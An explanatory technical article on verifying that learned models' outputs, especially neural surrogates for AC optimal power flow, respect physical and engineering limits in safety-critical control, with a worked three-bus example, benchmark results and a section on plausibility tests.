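# Checking that the outputs of learned models respect operating limits in safety-critical control

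## What is a learned model asked to respect in a control system?

A control system keeps a physical process close to a desired state by repeatedly measuring it and acting on it. Power grids, cars and chemical plants all depend on such systems, and a bad command can injure people or wreck equipment. Engineers call these systems operational technology, which NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) describes as programmable systems that detect or cause a direct change in the physical world. For most of the history of control systems, engineers wrote the rules that turn measurements into commands by hand. Learned models now often do part of that work. These are components whose behaviour is fitted to data, such as neural networks or agents built on language models. Because a learned model has no written rules to inspect, the assurance that its commands will respect the physics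 and the equipment has to come from elsewhere in the system.

### The control loop

Sensors measure the plant, the system under control, such as a turbine or a car. The model takes the measurements and proposes an action, such as a valve position, a braking force or a number of megawatts. A check compares the proposal with the plant's operating limits. If the proposal passes, an actuator (a motor, a valve, a breaker) carries it out, the plant responds, and the sensors measure the result. If it fails, the check may modify or reject it. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a pattern in which control passes after a rejection to a simple fallback controller whose safety has been established separately. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) calls this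 a separation of capability from authority. The learned component proposes actions, but its power to move anything physical depends on the check.

They also point out that information changes form several times around the control loop, from raw signal to learned representation to plan to physical motion, and that uncertainty can be lost at each change. A good benchmark score for the model alone is therefore weak evidence of how the whole loop will behave.

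One role for a learned model in a control system is as a surrogate, which imitates a slower solver or simulator. Surrogates could be useful to grid operators, who solve the same large optimisation problem repeatedly. According to *Optimal Power Flow and Formulation Papers*, from the US federal energy regulator FERC, operators solve an approximated form of it every year for planning, every day for the next day's market, and as often as every five minutes to balance supply and demand. In *Scaling Up Nonlinear Constraint Enforcement in Neural Networks via Adaptive Screening*, Goertzen, Bae and Azizan (2026) built a surrogate for a standard test grid with 118 buses, the nodes where lines, generators and loads meet. It took 6.1 milliseconds per case, while the conventional solver IPOPT took an average of 11.4 seconds. The comparison favours the surrogate, which ran 200 cases in one batch on a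 graphics processor while IPOPT ran them one at a time on two ordinary processor cores. But the surrogate was nearly 1,900 times faster, so it would probably still be faster in a fairer comparison.

In other systems the model is the controller, and its output is the command. Zheng and colleagues cite an emergency braking system for cars whose controller was trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and reward. Some modern programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that control a single machine or production line, run lightweight trained models for tasks such as load balancing, according to the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC, in *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*).

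Language-model agents are usually further removed from the actuator. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) reviews power-grid systems in which an agent reads an operator's request, picks a solver, runs it, interprets the logs and writes up the result, so a person often closes the control loop. Under the paper's design rule, the language model plans and explains, a trusted tool computes every number, and a verification gate tests each number before anyone sees it. The cybersecurity agencies place language models mostly in the business layers of an industrial company, away from the machinery, and advise that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

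### Constraints, feasible sets and residuals

A constraint is a condition that an output must satisfy. An equality constraint fixes a quantity exactly; for example, the power entering a node must equal the power leaving it. An inequality constraint allows a range, such as any load on a line up to its rating. In power systems, these two types roughly match the laws of physics and the engineering limits that *Constraint-Informed Active Learning for End-to-End ACOPF Optimization Proxies* (2025) distinguishes. An output that breaks a physical law describes a state the plant cannot reach. If somebody sends it to the plant anyway, the plant ends up in a different state (in a grid, the frequency drifts and other generators make up the difference). The plant can reach a state that breaks an engineering limit, such as a line's rating, but the line then overheats.

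Many constraints depend on the input. Write x for what the model receives, for instance the demand at every bus, and y for what it proposes. The feasible set for that input is

C(x) = {y : g(x,y) = 0, h(x,y) ≤ 0}

where g collects the equality constraints and h the inequality constraints, each arranged so that zero is the boundary. An output is feasible if it lies in C(x), within a stated tolerance. In *Unsupervised Learning for AC Optimal Power Flow with Fast Physics-Aware Layer* (2026) only the equalities contain the load, while the operating limits are fixed numbers. The feasible set moves with the load all the same, since an output has to satisfy both at once. A model thus has to learn a boundary that shifts from case to case, and for some inputs C(x) is empty.

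The residual is the amount by which an output violates a constraint. For an equality it is g(x,y), and for an inequality it is max(0, h(x,y)), which is the overshoot, or zero if there is none. Goertzen and colleagues combine both into one formula by giving every quantity a lower and an upper bound. Their residual is positive above the upper bound, negative below the lower bound and zero in between. An equality is the case where the two bounds are equal.

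A residual can be computed while the system is running because it requires the input, the output and a model of the plant, but not the right answer. Checking it requires a tolerance, because computer arithmetic almost never satisfies an equality exactly. *Optimization in Modern Power Systems* (Chatzivasileiadis, 2018), lecture notes from the Technical University of Denmark, gives about one millionth as the usual default in optimisation solvers. On a scale where 100 MW counts as 1, that is 100 watts, which no grid operator would notice. Residuals also have units, so an excess of 5 MW on a line and a voltage that is two hundredths too high can't be combined until someone decides how to weight them.

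Some limits apply to the present output, while others depend on the future state. A single comparison shows that a proposal of 150 MW exceeds a generator's maximum of 140 MW. But a car moving too fast to brake in time still satisfies the condition "no collision" until it hits the vehicle ahead, and by then no command can help. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) makes the same point about recovery manoeuvres, which work only while the system remains controllable. For this reason, Wan and colleagues call an action viable only if it keeps the system within its limits and leaves the fallback controller able to work afterwards.

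How far ahead a check must look depends on what counts as failure. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), most runtime filters for vehicles deal with collisions, road boundaries and the feasibility of the next manoeuvre. A command that passes these checks may still use up the budget that the vehicle needs to reach its remaining checkpoints. Similarly, a generator on a power grid can change its output only so fast (its ramp rate), so a dispatch that is acceptable at noon can leave it unable to reach the output required in the evening.

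Designers can put several kinds of check between the model and the actuator. A plausibility test compares an output with normal ranges, past values, redundant signals or a rough model to see whether it is credible. A constraint check recomputes the physical quantities that the output implies and compares each with its limit. A verified monitor is a runtime check with a mathematical proof that the system stays within its limits if the check passes and the proof's assumptions hold.

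### AC optimal power flow

In power grids, surrogates most often imitate AC optimal power flow (AC-OPF), the problem of finding the cheapest generator dispatch that satisfies the equations of an alternating-current grid and all its limits. A dispatch lists how much each generator should produce. Carpentier first formulated the problem in 1962.

Operating limits in an alternating-current grid involve more than total megawatts. The voltage at each bus has a magnitude and an angle, which is its position in the alternating cycle relative to the other buses. Each generator supplies active power, which does the useful work, and reactive power, which swings back and forth between sources and equipment and strongly affects voltage. The voltages at the two ends of a line determine the flow along it, so operators cannot set line flows directly.

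For the 118-bus test grid, the input in Goertzen and colleagues' experiment consists of 236 numbers (active and reactive demand at every bus) and the output of 344 (active and reactive power of 54 generators, voltage magnitude and angle at every bus). The output has to satisfy 835 constraints:

| Family | Requirement | Type | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active power balance | Generation minus demand at a bus equals the active power flowing out of it | Equality | 118 |
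| Reactive power balance | The same for reactive power | Equality | 118 |
| Reference angle | One bus has angle zero, since only differences matter | Equality | 1 |
| Generator range | Active and reactive output stay between minimum and maximum | Inequality | 108 |
| Voltage | The magnitude at each bus stays within its band | Inequality | 118 |
| Line rating | The flow at each end of a line stays below its thermal rating | Inequality | 372 |

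According to Chatzivasileiadis, voltage may typically deviate from its nominal value by at most 10%, and often by only 5%. Lines have ratings because current heats the conductor, so manufacturers of overhead lines state these ratings in amperes. Many public test grids list a power limit instead.

The power balance equations are quadratic in the voltages, which makes the problem non-convex, so a solver may settle on a dispatch that is cheaper than nearby ones but not the cheapest overall. Fifty years after Carpentier, FERC noted that the problem still had no fast and robust solution technique, and that a good one could save tens of billions of dollars a year. Checking a dispatch takes much less computation than finding the best one. *Scaling Laws for Physics-Aware ACOPF Surrogate Learning* (2026) notes that traditional methods efficiently solve the power flow equations alone, while the full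 optimisation with its inequalities is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. An operator can therefore take a proposed dispatch from a fast but untrusted source, calculate the flows it implies, and compare them with the limits, without solving the full optimisation.

### A grid with three buses

A grid with three buses is small enough to work through by hand. Bus 3 has a load of 150 MW. Generator 1, at bus 1, can produce between 0 and 140 MW at $20 per megawatt-hour, and generator 2, at bus 2, can produce between 0 and 100 MW at $40. Three identical lines join the buses in a triangle. Line 1-3 has a rating of 90 MW, and the other two have more capacity than they need.

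Engineers keep the equations linear by using an approximation called DC power flow, which despite its name does not involve direct current. It ignores line resistance and therefore losses, sets every voltage magnitude to its nominal value, and replaces the sine of the angle difference between two buses with the difference itself. The active power on a line is then the angle difference divided by the line's reactance, its opposition to alternating current. *Techno-economic criteria to evaluate power flow allocation schemes* (2020) explains that these assumptions mainly suit high-voltage transmission grids, where resistances are small. The error from replacing the sine is about 5% at a difference of 30 degrees and grows at larger differences. Chatzivasileiadis warns that the approximation loses accuracy as a grid approaches its limits, which is where limits matter. He adds that operators have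 to check its results with the full AC equations before relying on them.

Write g1 and g2 for the outputs of the two generators (not to be confused with the function g above), give each line a reactance of 1, and set the angle at bus 3 to zero. With angles δ1 and δ2 at the other buses, power balance requires

g1 = (δ1 − δ2) + δ1 = 2δ1 − δ2

g2 = (δ2 − δ1) + δ2 = 2δ2 − δ1

Solving for δ1, which is also the flow on line 1-3, gives

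flow on line 1-3 = (2/3)g1 + (1/3)g2

Power from bus 1 can reach the load directly or through bus 2. The route through bus 2 has twice the reactance of the direct line, so two thirds of the power flows along the direct line and one third flows through bus 2.

The equality constraint is g1 + g2 = 150. Substituting g2 = 150 − g1 makes the flow on line 1-3 equal to 50 + g1/3. Keeping that flow at or below 90 MW limits g1 to 120 MW, even though generator 1 can produce 140 MW. Generator 2 cannot exceed 100 MW, so g1 must be at least 50 MW. The feasible set is all dispatches (g1, g2) on the segment from (50, 100) to (120, 30).

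The cost is 20g1 + 40(150 − g1) = 6,000 − 20g1 dollars per hour. Each megawatt moved from generator 2 to generator 1 saves $20 per hour, so the cheapest feasible dispatch is the one with the largest permitted g1, which is (120, 30) at $3,600 per hour. Line 1-3 then carries 90 MW, exactly its limit, and line 2-3 carries the remaining 60 MW of the load. A prediction that shifts even one more megawatt to generator 1 therefore exceeds the limit on line 1-3.

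Without the line rating, the cheapest choice would be to run generator 1 at full output. The dispatch (140, 10) costs $3,200 and satisfies the power balance and both generator ranges, but it puts 96.7 MW on line 1-3, a residual of 6.7 MW. Some electricity markets clear this way, ignoring the network at first. The system operator then runs a power flow, finds the overloads and orders changes. In this example, the correction costs $400 an hour.

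In the same grid, the feasible set depends on the input. For a load of L megawatts, the line limit becomes g1 ≤ 270 − L. If the load rises from 150 to 160 MW, generator 1 has to come down from 120 to 110 MW, and generator 2 has to cover both the extra demand and that reduction. A model that had learned to raise every generator's output with the load would raise generator 1's output when it should lower it. Above 185 MW, the feasible set is empty even though the generators together could produce 240 MW, so the operator would have to cut off some of the load.

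The list above omits the N-1 criterion, which most real grids follow and which requires the system to stay secure after the loss of any single component. If line 2-3 failed here, line 1-3 would have to carry all 150 MW, regardless of the dispatch. The dispatch (120, 30) therefore satisfies the constraints above but would fail the N-1 criterion.

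## Why do accurate predictions still break limits?

Suppose a surrogate for the three-bus grid receives the load of 150 MW and predicts the dispatch (123, 27). The optimum is (120, 30), so the prediction for generator 1 is 2.5% too high. This error would overload line 1-3, which would carry 50 + 123/3 = 91 MW, 1 MW above its rating. The two outputs still add up to 150 MW, and both lie within the generators' ranges. The dispatch would cost $3,540 an hour, 1.7% less than the optimum.

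An equally large error in the other direction gives (117, 33). This dispatch costs $3,660 an hour, puts 89 MW on line 1-3 and is feasible. Papers on surrogates often report the average prediction error and the absolute difference from the optimal cost (the cost gap), and both are the same for these two dispatches. A signed cost gap is more informative because no feasible dispatch can cost less than the true optimum. If a surrogate's dispatch costs less than the solver's, it has usually broken a constraint.

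### The optimum sits on the limits

The optimal dispatch for the three-bus grid loads line 1-3 exactly to its rating, and optimal dispatches on larger grids tend to reach several limits at once. Engineers call a limit binding if the optimal solution just reaches it. If a model's errors are as often positive as negative, its prediction for a quantity at a binding limit will exceed that limit about half the time. Better accuracy makes these violations smaller but not less frequent. With ten binding limits and independent errors, only about one prediction in a thousand would respect all ten.

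If a limit applies to a single output, such as a generator's maximum, the designer can clip the output to its range. The prediction of 123 MW was below generator 1's maximum of 140 MW, so clipping would not have changed it. It broke the limit on line 1-3, where the flow depends on both generators.

Equality constraints are stricter, since an error in either direction violates them. A regression model that predicts every voltage and generator output separately will almost never produce numbers that balance to within one millionth. A model could reach the balanced dispatch (123, 27) by predicting only g1 and computing g2 as the remainder. *ML-OPF-Bench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the AC version of this approach to compare twelve methods. It takes the generator voltages and the active power of all generators but one from each model, then calculates the rest with a conventional power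 flow calculation. The power then balances, but the errors move into the calculated quantities. The remaining generator must supply any missing active power, and the reactive outputs follow from the voltages, so any of these can fall outside its range. With 35,000 training cases, reactive power was the largest violation for every AC method in the paper's data-scaling test.

Models are usually trained to minimize mean squared error, which averages over outputs and training cases, but an operator needs every limit to hold in the case at hand. In *LUMINA*, a study of surrogates that work on several grids, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) note that mean squared error gives no priority to feasibility when it conflicts with accuracy. In the three-bus grid, mean squared error treats 123 MW and 117 MW as equally good.

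Dispatches with nearly the right total cost can also violate limits. Liu and colleagues fitted a linear regression to DC dispatches for a 300-bus grid. The model's dispatches overloaded the network even though their average cost gap was only −0.003%. The researchers explain that moving generation between locations can change line flows considerably while barely changing the total cost.

Errors also tend to be larger where limits are tighter. Li and colleagues found that the error rises with the total load and is larger at buses with many connections (a correlation of 0.51). Lines also get closer to their limits under heavy load. Liu and colleagues tested this with a congested version of the 118-bus grid, on which the average dispatch error of an ordinary neural network rose from 0.3% to 87%. That test is harsher than a busy day on a familiar grid, because the operating limits changed too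 and the network received no information about the new ones. When they only made the loads more variable, the median AC error, violation or cost gap roughly doubled. Finding the worst input is a separate problem that neither test addresses.

In AC grids, unlike in the three-bus example, the feasible set can consist of separate pieces, and the cheapest dispatch can jump from one piece to another as the load changes. Bhan, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *GridSFM* that neural networks are continuous functions, so their output cannot jump. It has to pass through infeasible dispatches between the two pieces. More data can narrow the range of loads where this happens, but cannot remove it. Bhan and colleagues therefore train their surrogate, also called GridSFM, on a relaxed problem in which a dispatch may break constraints for a penalty, and they prove that this problem's feasible set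 has no gaps. The output then needs a repair step to become feasible for the original problem.

### The direction of an error

Two predictions with errors of the same size can miss the power balance by very different amounts. In the three-bus grid, the optimal angles are δ1 = 90 and δ2 = 60, in units where a difference of 1 carries 1 MW. Suppose a model predicts 91 and 61. The balance equations then imply generator outputs of 121 and 31 MW, each 1 MW from the optimal dispatch. If the model predicts 91 and 59 instead, each angle is still off by 1, but the implied outputs are 123 and 27 MW, each 3 MW from the optimal dispatch. The second prediction does worse because line flows depend on angle differences, and only that prediction gets the difference between buses 1 and 2 wrong.

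Kim, Conrad and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed but Not Physics-Consistent*, studied this effect on a 2,224-bus model of the British grid. Their surrogates had an easier task than optimal power flow. The generator dispatch was given, and the model only had to predict the voltage magnitude and angle at each bus. Write x* for the correct voltages and angles, e for the model's error, and r for the residual of the power balance equations. For small errors,

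r(x* + e) = r(x*) + Je + terms of order ‖e‖²

where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each residual changes with each voltage and angle. The correct solution has no residual, so r(x* + e) ≈ Je. In the three-bus grid, J has the rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2). It leaves the error (1, 1) unchanged and turns (1, −1) into (3, −3). On the British grid, the approximation Je was typically within 1% of the true change in the residual.

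The voltages in a grid tend to move together as loads change, so actual solutions occupy a small part of the space of conceivable voltages. Kim and colleagues took the solutions in their training data and used singular value decomposition, a standard technique, to find the directions in which they vary most. Sixteen directions for the magnitudes and sixteen for the angles covered 98.8% and 99.7% of the variation. If P is the projection onto the subspace that these directions span, any error splits into two parts:

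e = Pe + (I − P)e

The part inside the subspace, Pe, resembles a change from one ordinary operating state to another, so it implies moderate changes in the power at each bus. The part outside can give neighbouring buses slightly different voltages in a pattern that never occurs in normal operation. If the line between those buses has low impedance, even a tiny voltage difference implies a large flow.

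At each of 128 operating points, Kim and colleagues drew 32 random pairs of directions, with one direction in each pair inside the subspace and the other outside. For the median pair, J amplified the outside direction 1,563 times as much as the inside one. The ratio is smaller for the errors that surrogates make. The table gives this ratio for four surrogates, along with the average power mismatch at a bus in megavolt-amperes (MVA), a unit that combines active and reactive power.

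| Surrogate | Amplification outside relative to inside | Mean mismatch before projection (MVA) | Mean mismatch after projection (MVA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGNN-GC | 22.8 | 16.7 | 5.5 |
| GridSFM | 575.8 | 8.3 | 5.1 |
| gridfm-graphkit | 4.7 | 7.7 | 4.6 |
| LUMINA | 6.5 | 21.4 | 6.7 |

Kim and colleagues trained all four models from scratch on the British grid and adapted GridSFM and LUMINA to the new task, so these figures apply to the architectures, not the released models. They also subtracted each model's average training error before measuring the mismatch.

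PIGNN-GC and LUMINA predicted voltage magnitude and angle more accurately than a baseline that ignored the input and always predicted each bus's average voltage. Their angle errors were 0.8 and 1.4 degrees, against 6.8 for the baseline. Yet both models violated the power balance more than the baseline, which had a mean mismatch of 12.1 MVA. This is presumably because the average voltages at least form a pattern typical of the grid.

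The last column shows the effect of discarding the part of each prediction that lies outside the subspace. This projection requires no retraining, takes almost no time, and reduced the mean mismatch by 38% to 69%. The voltage magnitudes also became more accurate in all four models, but the angles of gridfm-graphkit became less accurate because the projection removes some real variation along with the error.

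A prediction can still be infeasible after projection. The subspace is flat, while the set of solutions to the AC equations is curved, so projecting even a perfect prediction unbalances it. Kim and colleagues projected the correct solutions and found a mean mismatch of about 4 MVA, which rose to almost 9 MVA when they shifted load between regions in a way that the training data had not covered. Projection reduced gridfm-graphkit's worst mismatch at any bus from 1,888 to 508 MVA, which is still the output of a sizeable power station. Kim and colleagues measured only the power balance, and a prediction that balances can still overload a line.

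### GridSFM on two test grids

Microsoft's GridSFM, released in May 2026, is a network with about 15 million parameters, trained on roughly 540,000 scenarios from 54 grids so that it can handle different grid layouts. Its model card, *Grid Small Foundation Model (GridSFM)* (2026), reports a median cost gap of 2.4% on held-out scenarios from those grids. But it also states that the outputs carry no exact physical guarantees and that the model is not for real-time grid operation.

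In *Benchmarking a Grid Foundation Model for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Kemabonta, Ombuki and Abdelnour (2026) checked whether the foundation model's predictions are feasible. They used two synthetic grids, a 2,000-bus grid on the footprint of Texas and a 500-bus grid on that of South Carolina, and generated 500 scenarios for each. The scenarios had changed loads, failed lines or generators, reduced line ratings or different amounts of renewable power. They ran the model as released ("zero-shot") and after fine-tuning on 10, 100 and 1,000 solved scenarios from the same grid. They computed the reference solutions with IPOPT, a conventional solver.

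| Grid | Version | Median cost gap | Median worst bus mismatch | Cases with an overloaded line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Zero-shot | 5.36% | 648 MW | 100% |
| Texas | 10 scenarios | 0.87% | 164 MW | 99.8% |
| Texas | 100 scenarios | 0.44% | 89 MW | 24.1% |
| Texas | 1,000 scenarios | 1.36% | 56 MW | 17.9% |
| South Carolina | Zero-shot | 46.0% | 325 MW | 100% |
| South Carolina | 10 scenarios | 4.51% | 166 MW | 100% |
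| South Carolina | 100 scenarios | 8.56% | 59 MW | 100% |
| South Carolina | 1,000 scenarios | 1.08% | 56 MW | 100% |

With 100 training scenarios, the Texas model came within 0.44% of the optimal cost in the median case. But almost a quarter of its predictions overloaded a line, and in the median case the power at the worst bus was off by 89 MW. For IPOPT's own solutions, this mismatch was below 0.001 MW. The version with 1,000 scenarios had three times the cost gap but fewer overloads and a smaller mismatch, so choosing between the two by cost would have favoured the less feasible model. (Kemabonta and colleagues caution that they selected the versions on different validation data, which makes the trend in the cost gap unreliable.)

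On the South Carolina grid, every prediction from every version overloaded at least one line. Fine-tuning still reduced the median number of overloaded lines from 149 to 32. The percentages in the table do not reflect this improvement because they count any case in which at least one line exceeds its rating by 0.1% or more. The limits on this grid also seem hard to meet, since one of the conventional solvers exceeded ratings in nearly all cases, although IPOPT did not.

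The predicted power does not balance, so these overloads occur in a state the grid cannot reach, and the actual flows might be better or worse. Liu and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by solving the power flow first.

A software error may account for some of GridSFM's poor results. In *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence*, Peng and Jagadeesan Nair (2026) tested the same version of the code by describing one grid to the model in different ways, for example by renumbering the buses. The model's answer should have stayed the same, but it changed, and they traced this to several faults in how the software prepares its input, including an indexing bug. Nobody has yet tested a repaired model, so it is unclear how much of the mismatch would disappear.

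Kemabonta and colleagues found that GridSFM violated none of the simpler limits, which apply to voltages, generators and the angle difference across a line. The model predicts voltages and generator outputs directly, so a designer can clip them to their limits, as Bhan and colleagues do in a newer version of GridSFM.

Other surrogates have much smaller violations. *Towards Generalization of Graph Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) presents HH-MPNN, a model with cost gaps below 1% on all the grids tested. Its largest remaining violations are in the power balance, at 0.0001 to 0.01 per unit, or up to about 1 MW on the usual scale. *GENCO* (2026) compares another surrogate with HH-MPNN on a 2,000-bus grid. HH-MPNN had the lower cost gap, but GENCO had the lower average line overload, at 0.000023 MVA compared with 0.0028 MVA. A small average can still hide a serious violation.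 Over 3,000 lines, an average of 0.0028 MVA could mean 3,000 negligible overloads or a single one of more than 8 MVA.

### Predictions as starting points

An infeasible prediction can still be useful as a starting point for a conventional solver, because the solver enforces the constraints itself. Kemabonta and colleagues tested this on 50 scenarios per grid. On the South Carolina grid, starting from the predictions of a GridSFM model fine-tuned on 1,000 scenarios made IPOPT 1.55 times as fast on average. On the Texas grid, the speedup was 1.12 times, which was not statistically significant. Starting from zero-shot predictions made IPOPT almost four times slower on South Carolina, but 1.22 times as fast on Texas. Whenever both runs converged, IPOPT reached the same cost with and without the prediction.

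The speedups are less impressive next to simpler alternatives. Starting from a DC solution made IPOPT 1.48 times as fast on South Carolina and 1.17 times as fast on Texas. Starting from the exact solution made it only 1.49 and 1.17 times as fast, so a better surrogate could gain little with this solver and these settings. These figures all exclude the time needed to produce the starting point.

Developers of GridSFM report larger benefits. In Microsoft's own test on 54 grids, the predictions made IPOPT 1.45 times as fast, while DC solutions had almost no effect and exact solutions made it 2.84 times as fast. Bhan and colleagues cut the number of solver iterations on a 2,000-bus Texas grid by a factor of about 7.5. The results are not directly comparable, because their newer model includes a power flow calculation in its fine-tuning and the 7.5 figure counts iterations rather than time. The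 difficulty of the cases may also matter. Bhan and colleagues note that raising the load on this grid by less than 10% increased IPOPT's solution time from 24 to 83 seconds. IPOPT solved Kemabonta and colleagues' Texas cases in about 6 seconds, which left less time to save.

### What a penalty can and cannot do

Since mean squared error ignores the constraints, an obvious remedy is to add a penalty for violating them to the training loss. The three-bus grid shows why this discourages violations without ruling them out. Let v be the overload on line 1-3 in megawatts. Each megawatt of overload allows generator 1 to produce 3 MW more and saves $60 an hour. A model trained to minimise the cost plus a quadratic penalty with weight ρ therefore minimises

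3,600 − 60v + ρv²

The minimum is at v = 30/ρ. With ρ = 30, the overload is 1 MW and the dispatch is (123, 27), so a perfectly trained model would produce the infeasible prediction from the start of this section. Raising ρ to 300 reduces the overload to 0.1 MW, but no finite weight reduces it to zero.

With a linear penalty, ρv, the minimum is exactly at the limit if ρ is above 60, because the penalty for any overload is then larger than the saving. If ρ is below 60, the model overloads the line until generator 1 reaches its maximum of 140 MW. The designer therefore has to know how much relaxing each constraint would save, which on a real grid varies by line and by hour. *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon, 2026) states the general rule that a large enough linear penalty can be exact, while a quadratic one generally becomes exact only as its weight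 goes to infinity.

Training may fail to find the minimum even when the penalty is exact. Wiedemann and colleagues used a linear penalty to train networks to fit noisy data with a curve that must never decrease. Only 2 of 100 runs ended without violations. They attribute this to drift. The penalty is zero once the network satisfies a constraint, so further training on the data can bring the violation back. The violations were tiny and affected 0.6% of the points on average, which many applications could tolerate. But the problem had only one input and one constraint, far fewer than any power grid has.

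Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, criticise the cruder method of adding the constrained quantity itself to the loss with a fixed weight. In the three-bus grid, this would mean charging for every megawatt on line 1-3, including those within its rating. The best dispatch is still (140, 10) if the charge is below $60. Above $60, it is (50, 100), which is feasible but costs $5,000 an hour. No charge makes (120, 30) the only best dispatch. Ramirez et al. prove that the same can happen in non-convex problems. Lowering the weight also relaxes a safety requirement, but can look like routine tuning.

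Ramirez and colleagues recommend methods that adjust the weights on constraints during training. One of these, the augmented Lagrangian, raises the weight on a constraint while the model violates it and adds a quadratic penalty. In Wiedemann and colleagues' experiment, 73 of 100 runs with this method ended without violations. But Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a model can satisfy a constraint on its training data and violate it on new data.

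Penalties for constraint violations have had mixed results on power grids. Liu and colleagues added a fixed-weight penalty to an ordinary neural network for the 118-bus grid. With the DC equations, the penalty reduced their combined violation score from 0.030 to 0.005. With the AC equations, the score stayed about the same, going from 0.076 to 0.078, while the prediction error more than tripled. They did not tune each method exhaustively, so better weights might have improved the results. Peng and Jagadeesan Nair trained four models on a 500-bus AC grid with a penalty for constraint violations, and every prediction they evaluated was still infeasible.

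Adaptive weights have done better. *LUMINA* (Jin, Song and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the same project as Li and colleagues' study, trained a model on grids with 30 and 57 buses and tested it on an unfamiliar grid with 118. Using an augmented Lagrangian, which adapts the weights during training, reduced the model's violation score from 12.3 to 0.9. The predictions were within 0.1% of the optimal cost even without generation cost in the loss. Adding it made them slightly cheaper but increased the constraint violations.

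### Larger models and larger grids

Researchers often improve neural networks by making them larger and training them on more data. *Scaling Laws for Physics-Aware ACOPF Surrogate Learning* measures how far this helps on a 2,000-bus grid, with models of 100 to 671 million parameters and 48,000 to 240,000 training cases. For models trained with mean squared error, the prediction loss falls roughly as

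N^(−0.95) · D^(−0.60)

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of cases. For models trained with the augmented Lagrangian, the study tracks the sum of prediction loss and constraint violation, which falls more slowly, as N^(−0.28) · D^(−0.29). If this trend continued far beyond the tested range, reducing the sum to a tenth would take more than fifty times the parameters and fifty times the data. A power law of this kind never reaches zero.

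Changing the loss reduced violations much more. With the largest model and 192,000 cases, the augmented Lagrangian produced about 19 times less violation than mean squared error. Training took 2.4 times as long, and the prediction loss was 32% higher. The extra training time would hardly matter for a model that an operator trains once and uses every five minutes.

With both methods, violations grow with the size of the grid. The same study trained models of equal size on eight grids, from 30 to 10,000 buses. The violation per bus grew as the number of buses to the power of 1.20 for models trained with mean squared error, and to the power of 0.51 for those trained with the augmented Lagrangian. Doubling the grid thus multiplies the violation per bus by 2.3 and 1.4, respectively. These exponents are rough. In Jin and colleagues' benchmark, the violation score of a model trained with mean squared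 error rose from 0.7 on 118 buses to 15.4 on 500, but barely changed between 500 and 2,000.

The improvement also differs between constraints. The augmented Lagrangian reduced the exponent for active power balance from 1.27 to 0.40, but it reduced the exponent for line limits only from 1.23 to 1.07. On the largest grids, violations remained large enough that *Scaling Laws for Physics-Aware ACOPF Surrogate Learning* recommends either repairing the predictions or passing them to a solver as starting points.

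## What can plausibility tests catch, and what do they miss?

Engineers tested sensor readings for plausibility long before learned models processed them. AUTOSAR, a partnership of carmakers and suppliers that sets vehicle software standards, defines a plausibility check in its *Explanation of Error Handling on Application Level* (2024) as a condition on one or more variables that software can evaluate at run time. Programmers can write the check as a simple if-statement. It needs little memory and usually takes a predictable time, so it can run in every control cycle. The designer has to supply the knowledge it relies on, such as the car's top speed or the engine's lowest temperature.

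### Three levels of test

*A Plausibility-based Fault Detection Method for High-level Fusion Perception Systems* (Geissler, Unnervik and Paulitsch, 2020) uses three levels of plausibility test. A single-signal test needs only one value and perhaps its history. A redundancy-based test compares two sources for the same quantity, and a model-based test compares a value with what other quantities imply.

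| Level | Kind of rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single-signal | Range | A vehicle moves at no more than 80 m/s |
| Single-signal | Rate of change | A car's speed changes by no more than 1 m/s within 0.1 s |
| Redundancy-based | Agreement | Two sensors in the same place report temperatures within 2 degrees of each other |
| Model-based | Deviation from a rough model | Engine speed and gear ratio imply a road speed within 5% of the measured one |

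The limit of 80 m/s comes from Geissler and colleagues. AUTOSAR describes the other rules without fixing numbers, so those tolerances are only illustrations. (A change of 1 m/s in 0.1 s means braking at 10 m/s², about the most that ordinary tyres manage on a dry road.)

Comparing values can expose errors that range tests miss. Suppose a surrogate for the three-bus grid computes in units of 100 MW, and a software error treats its output as megawatts. The optimal dispatch of 120 and 30 MW then arrives as 1.2 and 0.3 MW. Both values lie within the generators' ranges, but they add up to only 1.5 MW, while the load is 150 MW.

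AUTOSAR's guide lists several limits of these tests. They detect wrong values, but generally not late messages or steps that run in the wrong order. If two redundant values disagree, the comparison alone cannot show which one is wrong. The ranges also need maintenance, and outdated checks left in production code are a risk. The guide is mainly about random faults, such as a failing sensor, though it notes that design faults can have the same symptoms. An error in a learned model is more like a design fault, because it recurs whenever the input does and a second copy of the model reproduces it.

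Geissler and colleagues tested the three levels on simulated roadside sensors, including a 600-metre stretch of motorway with 12 radars whose fields of view overlap. Their software gives every reported object a probability of existence. The probability falls if the object is too large or too fast, is off the road, or should be hidden behind another object. A model-based rule applies to objects less than 2 m long and wide that move faster than 20 m/s, a speed that pedestrians and cyclists do not reach.

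The researchers then introduced faults. When they turned one radar by a few degrees, it missed more objects and the average probability of existence dropped on the road nearby. When they made one radar accept objects on too little evidence, the miss rate rose at its two neighbours because they could not confirm the phantom objects it reported. An engineer going by miss rates alone would have replaced two working sensors. The analysis assumes that only one sensor fails at a time.

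### Tests for the outputs of learned models

Many plausibility tests for learned models come from perception, where a neural network finds objects in camera, radar or lidar data. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Sena Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) describes monitors that look for inconsistencies over time and space. One flags objects that flicker, appearing and disappearing in successive video frames. Another learns which sizes objects usually have at each position in the image. Neither needs access to the network's internals. But the flicker monitor cannot catch a consistent error, such as a pedestrian missed in every frame, because nothing flickers.

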